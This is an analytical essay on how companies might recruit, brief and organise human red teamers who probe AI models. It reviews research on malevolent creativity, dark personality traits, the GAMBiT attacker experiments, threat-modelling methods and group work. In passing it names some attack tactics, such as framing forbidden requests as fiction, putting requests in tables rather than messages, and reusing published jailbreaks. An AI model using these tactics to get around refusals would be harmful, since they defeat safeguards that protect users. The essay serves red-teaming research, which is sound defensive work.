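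The number of ideas carries over more reliably. Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to reappraise*, gave 73 women the revenge test and, one to two weeks later, asked them to think of ways to see an infuriating situation that would make them less angry. Women who had more ideas for revenge also had more ideas for calming down. Since the tasks have opposite purposes and took place on different days, a general ability to produce ideas explains this better than a bad mood does. However, the women whose revenge ideas were the most harmful came up with fewer valid ways of calming down. This is a small reason not to hire red teamers for the viciousness of their ideas, because they also need to see the same situation differently when an approach fails.

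### Why dark traits predict questionnaires better than ideas

A company might think it should hire people who resemble criminals in character. Psychologists would probably look for such people by measuring the dark tetrad, four traits: narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and sadism (enjoyment of cruelty). The first three make up the dark triad.

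These traits do predict scores on the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, the self-report questionnaire. *Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders* (Szabó, Körmendi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which the items about hurting people correlated at 0.58 with Machiavellianism, 0.45 with psychopathy and 0.38 with narcissism. Those are large correlations for personality research. But the 2025 review by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues reports that the links shrink or disappear when independent raters judge the originality of people's ideas.

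Much of the difference probably comes from the questionnaire. People report on it how often they deceive and punish others, and they report much the same behaviour on a Machiavellianism scale, so the two would correlate even if creativity had nothing to do with it. The same person also fills in both, so someone who admits to lying on one will admit to it on the other. The questionnaire hardly measures originality, whereas raters see only the ideas, and callousness doesn't make an idea unusual.

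However, Szabó and colleagues cite research in which highly Machiavellian people gave fewer and less original answers on divergent thinking tests, but more of their answers were malicious. They also report that narcissists rate their own creativity highly, but that objective tests of their creativity give inconsistent results. An interviewer who asks applicants how inventive they are would therefore tend to favour narcissists.

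Antagonism overlaps with the dark traits, and it did predict performance in Graz. Perchtold‐Stefan and colleagues argue that antagonistic people can't simply be more willing to write nasty things down, because their ideas were more numerous (*r* = 0.30) as well as more harmful. But the count includes only harmful ideas, so anyone who holds back out of scruple will have a lower count too. Willingness could explain most of the result, and a red team can expect the assignment itself to make people willing.

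Dark traits might still affect what people do with their ideas. The 2025 review speculates that narcissists overestimate how well their deceptions will work, that psychopathic people who feel provoked choose the most damaging idea over the cleverest, and that Machiavellian people judge their options more realistically. Nobody has tested these claims. If the review is right about Machiavellian people, their more realistic judgment would matter most for attacks that take a long time to set up.

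The study closest to red teaming is a doctoral thesis by Sitarz (2026), *Personality Influences on Cyber Intrusion Behavior*. The 196 participants completed personality questionnaires and described how they would carry out a computer intrusion. Psychopathy predicted persistence, boldness and high-risk tactics, and Machiavellianism was associated with deception. Creativity was associated with openness to experience, an ordinary personality trait that covers curiosity and imagination. The intrusions were hypothetical and Sitarz describes the work as exploratory, but the results fit the rest of the evidence, in that dark traits seem to influence an attacker's style more than the originality of the attack.

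These traits may also influence who applies. *Psychological Profiling of Hacking Potential* examined interest in authorised ("white hat") hacking, criminal ("black hat") hacking, and "grey hat" hacking, which falls between the two. People in all three groups scored high on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If red team applicants already score higher than most people on these traits, selecting for even higher scores is unlikely to achieve much.

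### Prison officers and prisoners

In the prison comparison mentioned earlier, police officers did better on a revenge test than inmates, who should have done very well if criminal character were what mattered. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues suggest in the 2025 review that the officers had built up a larger stock of ideas by watching what offenders do.

This is plausible and would be useful to a company if true, but the comparison can't rule out other explanations. The officers may have had more schooling or more practice at writing. Inmates also have good reason not to write down plans for hurting people while the state controls their release. The review cites the same study when noting that some participants refuse to think of anything unethical, but it doesn't report whether inmates refused more often than officers.

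Szabó and colleagues studied differences among offenders by surveying 130 men in a maximum-security prison in Romania. The men filled in the malevolent creativity questionnaire, a 12-item measure of the dark triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and scales for self-esteem and self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to cope with problems. Only Machiavellianism predicted ideas about hurting people. Machiavellianism and self-efficacy predicted lying, and none of the traits predicted playing tricks. The psychopathy scale could easily have missed a real link, because it was unreliable in this sample (Cronbach's alpha was 0.50, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

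Average scores on the items about hurting people, which range from 0 to 24, rose with the number of convictions and then fell among the men with the most. Men with one conviction averaged 2.2. The next two groups, with roughly two to four convictions, averaged 4.8 and 6.8, and the men with the most convictions averaged 4.0.

The researchers expected violent offenders to report more harmful ideas than non-violent ones. Instead, violent offenders averaged 3.4 ideas and non-violent offenders 4.7, a difference the researchers reported as significant (*p* = 0.04). However, they used a one-tailed test, which is legitimate only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, and their 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The safest reading is that there was no clear difference between the groups.

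This study used the questionnaire, so it measured how often inmates say they have harmful ideas, not how good the ideas are, and it can't show that experienced offenders are more original. Together with the comparison of officers and inmates, it gives a company little reason to seek out people with criminal records, and some reason to consider people whose jobs involve watching offenders closely, such as fraud investigators and content moderators.

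However, observed ideas are things somebody has already done, so a rater who has never worked in a prison may find an officer's idea very original when every inmate knows it. This may not matter to an AI developer, because a trick that is common among fraudsters is still a new kind of attack if nobody has tried it on a model. But someone who knows only the published jailbreaks will bring mostly attacks that the developer's staff have also read about.

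### Defining the problem

Before people have ideas, they have to decide what the problem is, which psychologists call problem construction. The 2025 review cites meta-analyses in which people who were better at defining problems scored higher on creativity tests (average correlation 0.29). They also had more creative personalities and made more creative products (0.23 to 0.25). The 0.29 correlation is modest but, according to the review, similar in size to the one between laboratory tests of divergent thinking and real-life creative achievement.

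No one has yet designed a problem construction test for malevolent creativity, but some participants in Graz redefined the problem without being asked. In the scenario where a neighbour refuses to pay, one wrote that the real problem was the lack of a written agreement. This answer earns no credit on the revenge test because it harms nobody. In a red team, redefining the problem might be the most valuable sort of thinking. If one person defined an assignment as talking a chatbot out of a refusal and another defined the same assignment as finding out which material an agent trusts without checking, they would try entirely different kinds of attack.

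Problem construction may also explain why aggressive people produce more harmful ideas only on some problems. In an earlier study that the review describes, people with high implicit aggression (a hostile way of interpreting events that they may not be aware of) had more malevolent creative ideas than others when the problem was an aggressive one. They didn't have more when the problem called for helping someone, presumably because they didn't see it as a fight. They might not see testing software as a fight either, if the software doesn't look like an opponent.

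### Professional attackers on a simulated network

None of the people in these studies attacked anything. The best data on people who did come from a project called GAMBiT. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded it to find out whether network defenders can exploit attackers' mental habits. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, describe how skilled attackers each spent two eight-hour days on a private copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines. Everyone started from the same computer with the same tools. They had to break in, map the network, find valuable files and copy them out, and their objectives changed every four hours. Software recorded their keystrokes, commands and network traffic.

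The researchers ran three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025. In two of them they planted lures, such as accounts whose names suggested administrator powers they didn't have. The other round, without lures, was the control.

Before they began, participants took four psychological scales, none of which measures creativity. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures reflective thinking, or whether people override a tempting but wrong first answer. The General Risk Propensity Scale measures willingness to take risks. The other two measure how well people resist the influence of positive and of negative wording when they make decisions.

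Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, tested whether these scales predicted which techniques people used. They analysed data from 33 security professionals, 17 from the control round and 16 from the second round with lures. They left out the first round because its design was different, and excluded 31 other people whose data were incomplete.

The recruitment figures suggest a fairly innocent explanation for losing 31 people and keeping 33. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, report that 64 people had a place in these two rounds and 42 finished. The 31 are therefore probably 22 who never finished and nine who did but left gaps in their data. Still, the 33 came from a pool of 238 people who expressed interest. They passed a screening and a skills test, stayed for two full days and filled in the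 forms, so they may well be more patient than attackers in general.

To count techniques, the project used a system that raises an alert when it detects suspicious network traffic. A language model sorted the alerts into 11 standard categories. Of the 1,964 uses of techniques it found, 71% were reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target. These counts would leave out attacks that were too quiet or unusual to raise an alert, which are the most relevant ones for a study of originality.

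Twelve of the 44 combinations of scale and technique were statistically significant. Reflective thinking had the most effects:

- People who scored one standard deviation higher on reflective thinking used 2.3 times as much lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to another. They used credential access, or stealing login details, only 0.42 times as much. They also did less reconnaissance.
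- People who scored one standard deviation higher on risk propensity did about three times as much initial access, which means getting into a system in the first place, and about three times as much collection, which means gathering data to steal.

The paper presents such ratios as relative to reconnaissance, but it also reports a coefficient for reconnaissance itself. This suggests that each ratio describes only how the use of its own technique changes.

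Kim and colleagues interpret the first result as a more strategic approach, with less scanning and more movement towards a goal. That is plausible, but only 13 people did any lateral movement, so a few very active people could have had a large influence on the coefficient.

### Checking the GAMBiT statistics

The results depend on a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts. It assumes that the variance of each count, here the number of times someone used a technique, is about equal to the average the model predicts. In the GAMBiT data, the variance was 3.64 times what the model predicted. This excess is called overdispersion, and 3.64 is the dispersion ratio.

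The paper acknowledges the overdispersion but wrongly states that it makes the tests of individual coefficients more conservative. Uncorrected overdispersion makes them less conservative, because a model that underestimates the noise in the data also underestimates its standard errors. Chance patterns then look significant more often than they should.

A common approximate correction is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of the dispersion ratio, which divides each *z*-value by the same amount. Here that is the square root of 3.64, or about 1.91. The *z*-value for lateral movement falls from 3.47 to about 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Even the strongest result, for credential access, falls from 3.59 to about 1.9, so none of the twelve significant coefficients remains significant. If the correction were right for all 44 combinations, about 13 of them would have looked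 significant by chance alone.

The paper also tests whether each scale as a whole predicts use of any of the techniques. Dividing the chi-square values from these tests by 3.64 gives a more mixed result. The threshold for significance is 19.7.

| Scale | Reported chi-square | After dividing by 3.64 | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective thinking | 198.9 | 54.6 | Yes |
| Resistance to positive wording | 122.8 | 33.7 | Yes |
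| Resistance to negative wording | 48.4 | 13.3 | No |
| Risk propensity | 30.7 | 8.4 | No |

On this check, reflective people seemed to use a different mix of techniques, but the data don't reliably show which ones they preferred. The findings on risk propensity disappeared.

This check is approximate. It may be too harsh on the individual coefficients, since part of each standard error comes from differences in how active people were, which the model already allows for. But it may be too lenient on the scales as a whole, because the model doesn't allow for people having favourite techniques. If one reflective person favours lateral movement and uses it 50 times, the model counts this as much more evidence than it is. The GAMBiT data are public, so someone could refit the model with a method that allows for extra variation, such as negative binomial regression. *Risk Psychology and Cyber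 Attack Tactics*, a conference abstract on the same research, covers 64 participants, uses different models and calls the individual predictors "overall weak".

### Expertise and attack skill

Kim and colleagues also found no effect of expertise (*p* = 0.58), and suggest that ways of thinking may influence attackers' choices more than training does. Their model could hardly have shown this, because it had a separate coefficient for each psychological scale on each technique, but only one for expertise, on the overall amount of activity. If experts used some techniques more and others less, the differences could cancel out. Both groups had also passed the same skills test, so there were no beginners to compare with the experts.

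Beltz, Chen and colleagues measured progress instead, ranking how deep each person got into the network from 1 to 12. People with higher scores on the skills test got further (*p* = 0.042). The result is only just significant, and most participants never got past stage 2, but progress is closer to what an employer cares about than the number of alerts a person set off. The lures also had an effect, although Kim and colleagues found no effect of those either. In the control round, 68% of commands went to machines on the route to the target, compared with 50% in the round with lures.

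A companion study, *Understanding Cybersecurity Skill Levels Through Psychological Measures* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2025), looked for a link between the questionnaires and skill, using data from all 61 people who finished any of the three rounds. The researchers used machine learning to pick out the five questionnaire items that best predicted scores on the skills test. They then sorted people into three groups by their answers to those items and found that the groups had different skills scores.

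This is close to circular. Oh and colleagues chose the items because they predicted skill in these 61 people, so grouping the same people by those items was likely to produce groups that differed in skill. A convincing test would use new participants. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the expert and less expert groups on any of the four scales. Oh and colleagues describe their own results as preliminary and suggest that traits might serve as "auxiliary indicators" of skill. An employer who can give applicants the skills test has little need to predict their results from their traits.

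### Choosing red teamers

If a company gave applicants an ordinary creativity test and hired the top fifth, those hired would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on that test. Given the Graz correlation of 0.36, they should score about half a standard deviation above average on the revenge test. That would be 7.6 original harmful ideas across the four scenarios, compared with 5.4 for applicants chosen at random. This moderate gain would presumably be smaller for attacks on AI systems.

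The same calculation for antagonism gives 8.0 ideas, which is slightly better. A company still shouldn't hire for antagonism. Part of the advantage comes from a willingness to write down harmful ideas, and the originality advantage nearly vanishes when harmfulness is held constant. Antagonism also includes deceitfulness, and a red team is useful only if its members report honestly what they tried and what happened. Antagonistic people would presumably also be harder to work with.

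The 2025 review reports unpublished data in which 160 people predicted when they might carry out their revenge ideas. Those who did better on the revenge test were slightly more likely to say they would act if the wrongdoer was distant (*r* = 0.21) or if there would be no bad consequences (*r* = 0.17). These correlations are too small to justify turning anyone down, but a company should restrict and log access to unreleased models however pleasant its red teamers seem.

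The statistical evidence for choosing red teamers by their knowledge of attackers is weaker than the evidence for choosing them by creative ability, because it rests largely on one comparison with several possible explanations. But knowledge of attackers is easy to recruit for. A company can add someone who has investigated fraud or moderated extremist content to its red team without giving anybody a personality test, and that person is likely to know things its own engineers don't.

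The most direct method is a work sample, in which applicants do a small piece of the job. The GAMBiT skills test worked roughly like this, and it predicted progress through the network. None of the psychological scales has a well-supported link to anything an employer would want. For AI red teaming, a company could give applicants a few hours with a model instructed to protect something harmless, such as a secret word. Unlike a revenge test, this would show how people respond to refusals, whether they change their approach and whether their ideas work. An unfamiliar system would be best, because on a well-known chatbot applicants could seem inventive by reusing published jailbreaks they remember.

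A short work sample can easily miss people who find new kinds of attack, because such finds are rare. Suppose an applicant is as good as Ben in the earlier example, who found one previously unknown kind of attack in 40 attempts. In a 20-attempt trial, he has about a 60% chance of finding none (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60), and he would then look no better than someone who never finds any. It makes more sense to score how many different kinds of attack an applicant tries, including those that fail, since everyone tries some in an afternoon. If the company also gave each new recruit a short creativity test, it could check a year later whether either score had predicted who found something new.

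## Experiments on playing the adversary, assigned dissent and group work

Once a company has chosen its red teamers, it has to decide what to ask them to imagine and how closely they should work together. One obvious option is to have them play the attacker. Telling someone to act as a criminal can have several effects at once, some more useful to a red team than others.

A role can supply goals. Someone playing a fraudster looks for money, while someone playing a bitter former employee looks for ways to embarrass the company. A role can also supply knowledge, if the brief explains what such a person knows about the system and what tools they have. And it can give permission to break norms, so a polite person feels free to write something vicious or absurd. The instruction "imagine you are a criminal" gives plenty of permission but only a vague goal and no knowledge.

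### Attacker personas, prompt cards and checklists

In threat modelling, software engineers imagine attackers and list the ways they could attack a system, ideally before building it. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a comparison of three threat-modelling methods at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is close to a checklist. Analysts break a system into its components and check each one for standard types of threat, such as impersonating a user or knocking a service offline. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are a physical deck meant to start people brainstorming about whom an attack could hurt and about attackers' motives, resources and methods. The third method, "persona non grata", comes from DePaul University. A team invents a particular attacker, with motives,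 goals and skills, and works out how that person would misuse the system. One of Mead's examples is Mike, a contractor who installed equipment for a town's sewage system and wants revenge because the town wouldn't hire him. Mike is based on a man convicted in Australia over a sewage release in 2000.

More than 250 people took part, from beginners to working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers checked the threats the teams identified against a list that professionals had drawn up.

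| Method | Types of threat found | Agreement between teams | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Missed a fairly large share | Low | Fairly few |
| Security Cards | Almost all, across the teams | Low | Many |
| Persona non grata | A limited set | High | Few |

The ratings combine Mead's results with a 2018 evaluation by the Software Engineering Institute and a blog post from Carnegie Mellon University. According to the post, STRIDE teams' reports seemed to depend more on the members' backgrounds than on the method. STRIDE's error ratings come from separate research, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. For instance, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE and counted their valid threats per hour, mistakes and missed threats (*A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*).

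None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Teams using Security Cards collectively found almost every type only because different teams found different threats. The number of teams may also have helped, since in Mead's comparison 23 teams used the cards, 17 used personas and 13 used STRIDE. If each team has a 10% chance of reporting a rare threat, the chance that at least one does is 75% with 13 teams and 91% with 23.

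Low agreement between teams is an advantage for a company that uses several teams, though it is a defect for one that can afford only a single team. Suppose a system has ten kinds of weakness, and persona teams always report the same four, while each card team reports a random three. One persona team then finds more than one card team. But two card teams together find about five kinds on average, and ten find nearly all ten, while ten persona teams still find only the same four.

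Some of the false alarms may have been real threats that the professionals missed, because the researchers counted a threat as correct only if it was on the professionals' list. Mead acknowledges that the extra items might be false positives or "just unusual". Red teams are meant to come up with unusual ideas, and unlike a threat modeller, a red teamer can test whether they work. The personas' lower rate of false alarms would therefore matter mainly for attacks that take a long time to set up.

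Mead also reports a study of personas alone, in which 108 information security students worked in teams of three or four on a drone system. They produced 323 valid threats, or roughly 9 to 12 per team, presumably with a lot of overlap. One diagram shows an angry engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, a deceitful drone follower, a hacker who wants recognition and an angry activist. All five target the lead drone, mostly to seize control of it or disable it. The diagram groups threats by target, which explains some of this similarity. Still, it shows how a company could commission five distinct personas and get much the same attack from each.

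The institute has tried combining the methods. People first brainstorm with the cards, keeping even the ideas that seem illogical, then invent personas and drop any who are unlikely or have no realistic way to attack. Mead reports that this worked on a small example, but the institute, in its evaluation, calls the study of it inconclusive. Pruning is the risky step for a red team, because a new kind of attack may well look unrealistic at first. Mead suggests checking whether the discarded items correspond to real threats, and it would be sensible for a red team to do the same with its own rejects.

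### Forecasting what an opponent will do

Threat modellers mostly consider what an attacker could do. To predict what a particular attacker will do, people often imagine being that person. The best tests of this method, which involve strikes, takeovers and other disputes, suggest that it barely helps unless somebody else plays the other side.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) compared ways of predicting the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a battle for control of a US phone company and a standoff between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green disguised the names, and participants picked the most likely decision from a list. Some students relied on their own judgment, while game theorists could draw on their expertise. Other students role-played the people involved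 in the conflict, and the decision they reached was used as their forecast.

Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong tested the solitary version in *Role Thinking*, using nine conflicts. They asked 103 students and 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, to think about how each side would see the situation and to predict the decision.

| Method | Forecasts | Accuracy |
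|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Students' own judgment, eight conflicts | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists, eight conflicts | 101 | 31% |
| Thinking about the roles, students, nine conflicts | 107 | 33% |
| Thinking about the roles, naval postgraduates, nine conflicts | 101 | 31% |
| Students interacting in role, eight conflicts | 105 | 62% |
| Students interacting in role, nine conflicts | Not stated | 60% |

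With about 100 forecasts in each group, the small advantages of role thinking over guessing could easily be due to chance. Simulated interaction was more accurate than game theorists and unaided students in all eight of Green's conflicts, though the margins varied widely. In the water dispute, 90% of the simulations were right. In a protest by Dutch artists, only 29% were right, compared with 5% of forecasts by students using their own judgment. The most common answer from the simulations was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

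Expertise hardly helped in a related study either. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that both were only slightly better than guessing.

A plausible explanation is that a person thinking alone settles on a plan for the other side and keeps to it, while a real person in that role refuses, stalls or makes an unexpected offer. The experiments don't isolate this effect, because the simulations also involved several people talking. A fairer comparison would be with groups who discuss the conflict without taking roles. Extra time is a less likely explanation, because game theorists who spent longer on their forecasts did no better. The participants also chose from lists that researchers had mostly compiled after the conflicts ended. Green found no comparable tests apart from those by Green and Armstrong.

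Imagining being a criminal in response to a written prompt is role thinking, so on this evidence it shouldn't make people any better at predicting what criminals do. Red teamers are only partly in the position of those students, because the model they attack gives them real responses. But they don't deal with the other people in a real attack, such as the accomplice who wants a bigger share, the victim who becomes suspicious, or the security engineer who notices something odd and blocks the attack. These people hardly matter for a jailbreak that takes a single message, but they may determine which attack a criminal would choose for a fraud that uses an AI agent over several weeks. A company could have colleagues play them in that case.

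In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent and matching the exercise to the real situation in key respects. This is another reason to involve people with experience investigating fraud, although the students in the experiments did well without it.

Accurate forecasts are not necessarily original, however. A forecast counts as correct when it matches what people did, and what criminals do is often routine. Interactive role-play could help a company work out which known weakness a particular group would exploit first, but these results don't show that it would uncover new ones.

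### Eccentric poets and rigid librarians

The evidence that playing a role can make people more original comes from roles less sinister than an adversary. In *The Creative Stereotype Effect*, Dumas and Dunbar (2016) asked 96 American students to list uses for ten objects, such as a fork and a trumpet, with two minutes for each. They told a third of the students to imagine being an eccentric poet and another third to imagine being a rigid librarian, and gave the rest no role.

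Students in the poet role listed 92 uses on average, those without a role 78 and those in the librarian role 60. Only the gap between the poet and librarian groups was statistically significant. All three groups differed on originality. By the published averages, the poet group scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the students without a role, and the librarian group about 0.7 below. Field of study made no detectable difference, so physics and biology students did about as well as art and theatre students.

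In a second study, 105 psychology students played both the poet and the librarian, with five objects for each role. They again had more ideas as poets, and more original ones. Dumas and Dunbar report large effects of 0.84 standard deviations for the number of ideas and 0.67 for originality, but their own averages and standard deviations give only about 0.43 and 0.32. The reported figures appear to come from a formula for comparing two separate groups, which roughly doubles the effect when the same people are in both conditions. This study also had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether playing the poet helped or playing the librarian hurt.

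The role presumably worked by making strange answers feel appropriate, since pretending to be a poet doesn't teach anyone about forks. Software scored originality by measuring how distant an answer's words were from the object's name, based on a large collection of texts. An answer can score high and make no sense, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants attacks that work.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from experiments in which people control a character, or avatar, in a virtual world. In *Avatar-mediated creativity* (Guegan, Buisine and colleagues, 2016), engineers used avatars that looked like inventors. The review *Boosting Creativity through Users’ Avatars and Contexts in Virtual Environments* reports that the 54 participants had more ideas, and more unique ones, as inventors than with ordinary avatars or face to face.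 It also describes a 2017 experiment by De Rooij and colleagues with 61 people, in which an uncreative avatar reduced creativity and a creative one did no better than an avatar resembling the participant.

An inhibiting role did harm in both experiments that compared it with a neutral condition, while a liberating role helped in only one. It may therefore be more important to keep red team members from feeling like auditors filling in a form than to call them criminals.

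Roles also affect what people's ideas are about. In *Using avatars to tailor ideation process to innovation strategy*, employees of an innovation department looked for uses for smart windows on public transport. Those with inventor avatars concentrated on technology, and those with passenger avatars on passengers' needs. Attacker personas narrow a search in a similar way. A company could use this effect by giving each red teamer a different character, as long as the characters differ in knowledge and access, not just in their grievances.

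Playing a role may also hurt some kinds of work. In an experiment reported by Innovation Origins, people with a Leonardo da Vinci avatar produced 47% more ideas but did 38% worse on tasks with a single correct answer. If that holds up, a playful role might, like anger, suit the start of a project better than the slower work that follows.

### Devil's advocates and real disagreement

Some organisations assign a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, hoping to make everyone think harder. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned dissenter works as well as someone who really disagrees.

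Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), adapted from Nemeth's book, describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They believed they were exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written all the arguments in advance. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her on a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. That member's arguments were word for word the same in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

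In an earlier study, participants who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied whether participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or didn't know the advocate's opinion. Judged by the number and quality of participants' solutions, a sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position was less useful than someone who had argued for it without being asked to.

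Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This seems to conflict with the forecasting experiments, which produced good results even though everyone was pretending. The difference is probably that the role-players' moves had consequences inside the exercise, whereas a group can ignore a devil's advocate. For example, if the person playing the union refused an offer, the person playing management had to respond.

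The experiments are about how arguments affect colleagues. An AI model has no information about whether the person attacking it believes in the attack, so the results are relevant mainly to meetings where a red team decides which weaknesses to pursue. If most of the team thinks an agent's email filter is the weak point, appointing someone to argue that it's the calendar would probably achieve little. It would be better to ask everyone privately, before the first meeting, which part they expect to fail, and then put people who disagree on the same team.

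### Working apart and pooling the results

People who brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, even after duplicates are removed from the combined lists of those who worked alone. *Virtual brainstorming and creativity* cites research on three causes of the loss: people have to wait while others talk (production blocking), worry about what the group will think (social anxiety), and make less effort when others share the work (social loafing).

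How much of this applies to a red team depends on how its members work. Waiting is a severe problem if four people share one screen. Suppose each of them is as good as Ben from the earlier example, who finds one new kind of attack in 40 attempts on average. If they share a screen for long enough to make 40 attempts, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one new kind. If each has a separate screen, they make 160 attempts in the same time and the chance is 98%. To do as well on a shared screen, they would need their conversation to make each attempt about four times as likely to reveal something new. The calculation assumes that the four don't all have the same ideas, which is less realistic the more similar they are.

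Fear of judgment could be worse in red teaming than in ordinary brainstorming. A person might hesitate to tell a new colleague about an idea for extortion, or to try a childish trick while an experienced hacker is watching. Anonymous submissions would reduce this fear but make it easier to avoid work, since nobody could tell who did nothing. A company can avoid this tradeoff by having people submit under code names that only a coordinator can match to them.

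Exchange should help most when people know things the others couldn't have worked out alone. Red teamers have more of this knowledge to share than brainstormers do, because they have test results. If one person has noticed that a model refuses a request in a message but not in a table, a colleague who knows spreadsheets may see what else to try. *Virtual brainstorming and creativity* also cites an experiment by Forens and colleagues (2015) in which people who spoke to each other had more ideas, and more original ones, than people who communicated in writing. That suggests having red teamers talk after a period of separate work, instead of relying on a shared document.

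Sharing can make a team's attempts less varied, which a count of ideas doesn't show. When someone announces a trick that works, everyone is tempted to use it, and all four members of a team can end up wrapping forbidden requests in fiction. It would be safer for them to report successes at a fixed point than as they happen.

Experiments on malevolent creativity help little with any of this because they mostly test people one at a time. In the closest work, *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism?* tested in 307 undergraduates whether people attached to their own group have more original harmful ideas, particularly if they are hostile to another group or its members have provoked them. The results only partly supported this idea. They fit with the earlier suggestion that red teamers should compete with the model's defenders, but the participants weren't developing attacks together, so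 the study doesn't show whether group work causes the same losses for harmful ideas as for harmless ones.

### A team design to test

These results suggest that four red teamers could alternate between working separately and working together. None of the experiments behind these stages involved attacking AI.

| Stage | Nearest evidence | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Each person privately names the part most likely to fail, and the company puts people who disagree on the same team | Sincere dissenters in a compensation case | That disagreement about a weakness leads to new attacks |
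| Each works alone with prompt cards and a separate copy of the system | Brainstorming losses; teams listing threats to a drone and an app | That the gains survive when ideas have to work |
| A coordinator merges the logs and keeps the implausible ideas | Unusual threats missing from the professionals' list | That some of them are real |
| The team talks, with one of the developer's engineers playing the defence | Role-play forecasts of disputes | That interaction helps with novelty as well as prediction |
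| Everyone returns to separate work | No direct evidence | That people build on each other's finds without copying them |

Working separately in the second stage is the best-supported step, because waiting for a turn wastes time on any subject. The conversation with a defender is the most speculative, and a company short of time could skip it.

To test the design, a company would randomly assign teams of four to use it, to work together throughout, or to work separately throughout and pool their results at the end. Without the last group, a good result might only show that working separately is better than working together. Every team should get the same number of hours, and staff who don't know how a team worked should compare its successful attacks with a list of known kinds of attack. The instructions should be identical apart from the way of working, since wording can also affect the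 results.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If ordinary teams find four new kinds of attack on average and teams using the better design find six, the experiment needs about 20 teams in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes the counts vary no more than a Poisson distribution predicts. If the variance is twice as large, which is quite possible given how much attackers differ, each condition needs about 40 teams, or 160 people. Few companies employ that many red teamers, but the organiser of a large public exercise could assign its participants at random for little extra cost.

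## Experiments on instructions given to people and to AI attackers

Red teamers usually work from a written brief, which may ask for creative attacks, list the harms to look for or give examples of past successful attacks. Rewriting a brief costs a company far less than replacing its staff or reorganising its teams, so even a small increase in original attacks would be worthwhile. Psychologists have studied for decades how the wording of a task affects the originality of people's ideas, but not for attacks on AI systems. Feffer and colleagues have tested red-team briefs directly, but on AI attackers instead of people.

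### Asking people to be creative

In a typical experiment, everyone does the same divergent thinking task, but only some people are asked for creative, original or unusual answers. Christensen and colleagues reported in 1957 that such a request helps, and many others have since repeated the experiment. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 165 results from 38 studies. Asking for creativity raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations and left the number of ideas practically unchanged (0.02).

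The gain for a red team would probably be smaller. Some individual results were implausibly large, with extremes of 8.7 standard deviations in favour of ordinary instructions and 9.7 in favour of asking for creativity. When the researchers removed the most extreme originality results one at a time, the average fell to between 0.70 and 0.74. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may not have been published, and rated 25 of the 38 studies as weak. The gains in originality among college students (0.50, *p* = 0.07) and on tasks with a time limit (0.49, *p* = 0.11) were not statistically significant.

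Half a standard deviation would still be a good gain from one sentence of instruction. By the earlier calculation, hiring only applicants who score in the top fifth on a creativity test would bring a similar gain, though in the revenge test's total score rather than average originality.

Flexibility, the number of categories that a person's ideas fall into, matters more to a developer that wants different kinds of attack. After the researchers removed one extreme result, the meta-analysis estimated that asking people to be creative lowers flexibility by 0.85 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.95 to 1.26, too wide to show whether the instruction lowers flexibility or raises it. These studies therefore can't rule out that someone who tries hard to be original will come up with four unusual versions of a single trick.

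Asking for originality may also reduce the number of ideas, despite the average of 0.02. In *Ready, set, create* (2014), people were told to be creative in one task and to give as many ideas as possible in another. They gave better but fewer answers when told to be creative. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, predicted creativity only weakly when the goal was quantity, and more strongly when the goal was creativity. A brief that asks a red team for as many attacks as possible might therefore favor recruits who write quickly, while one that asks for original attacks might favor recruits who reason well.

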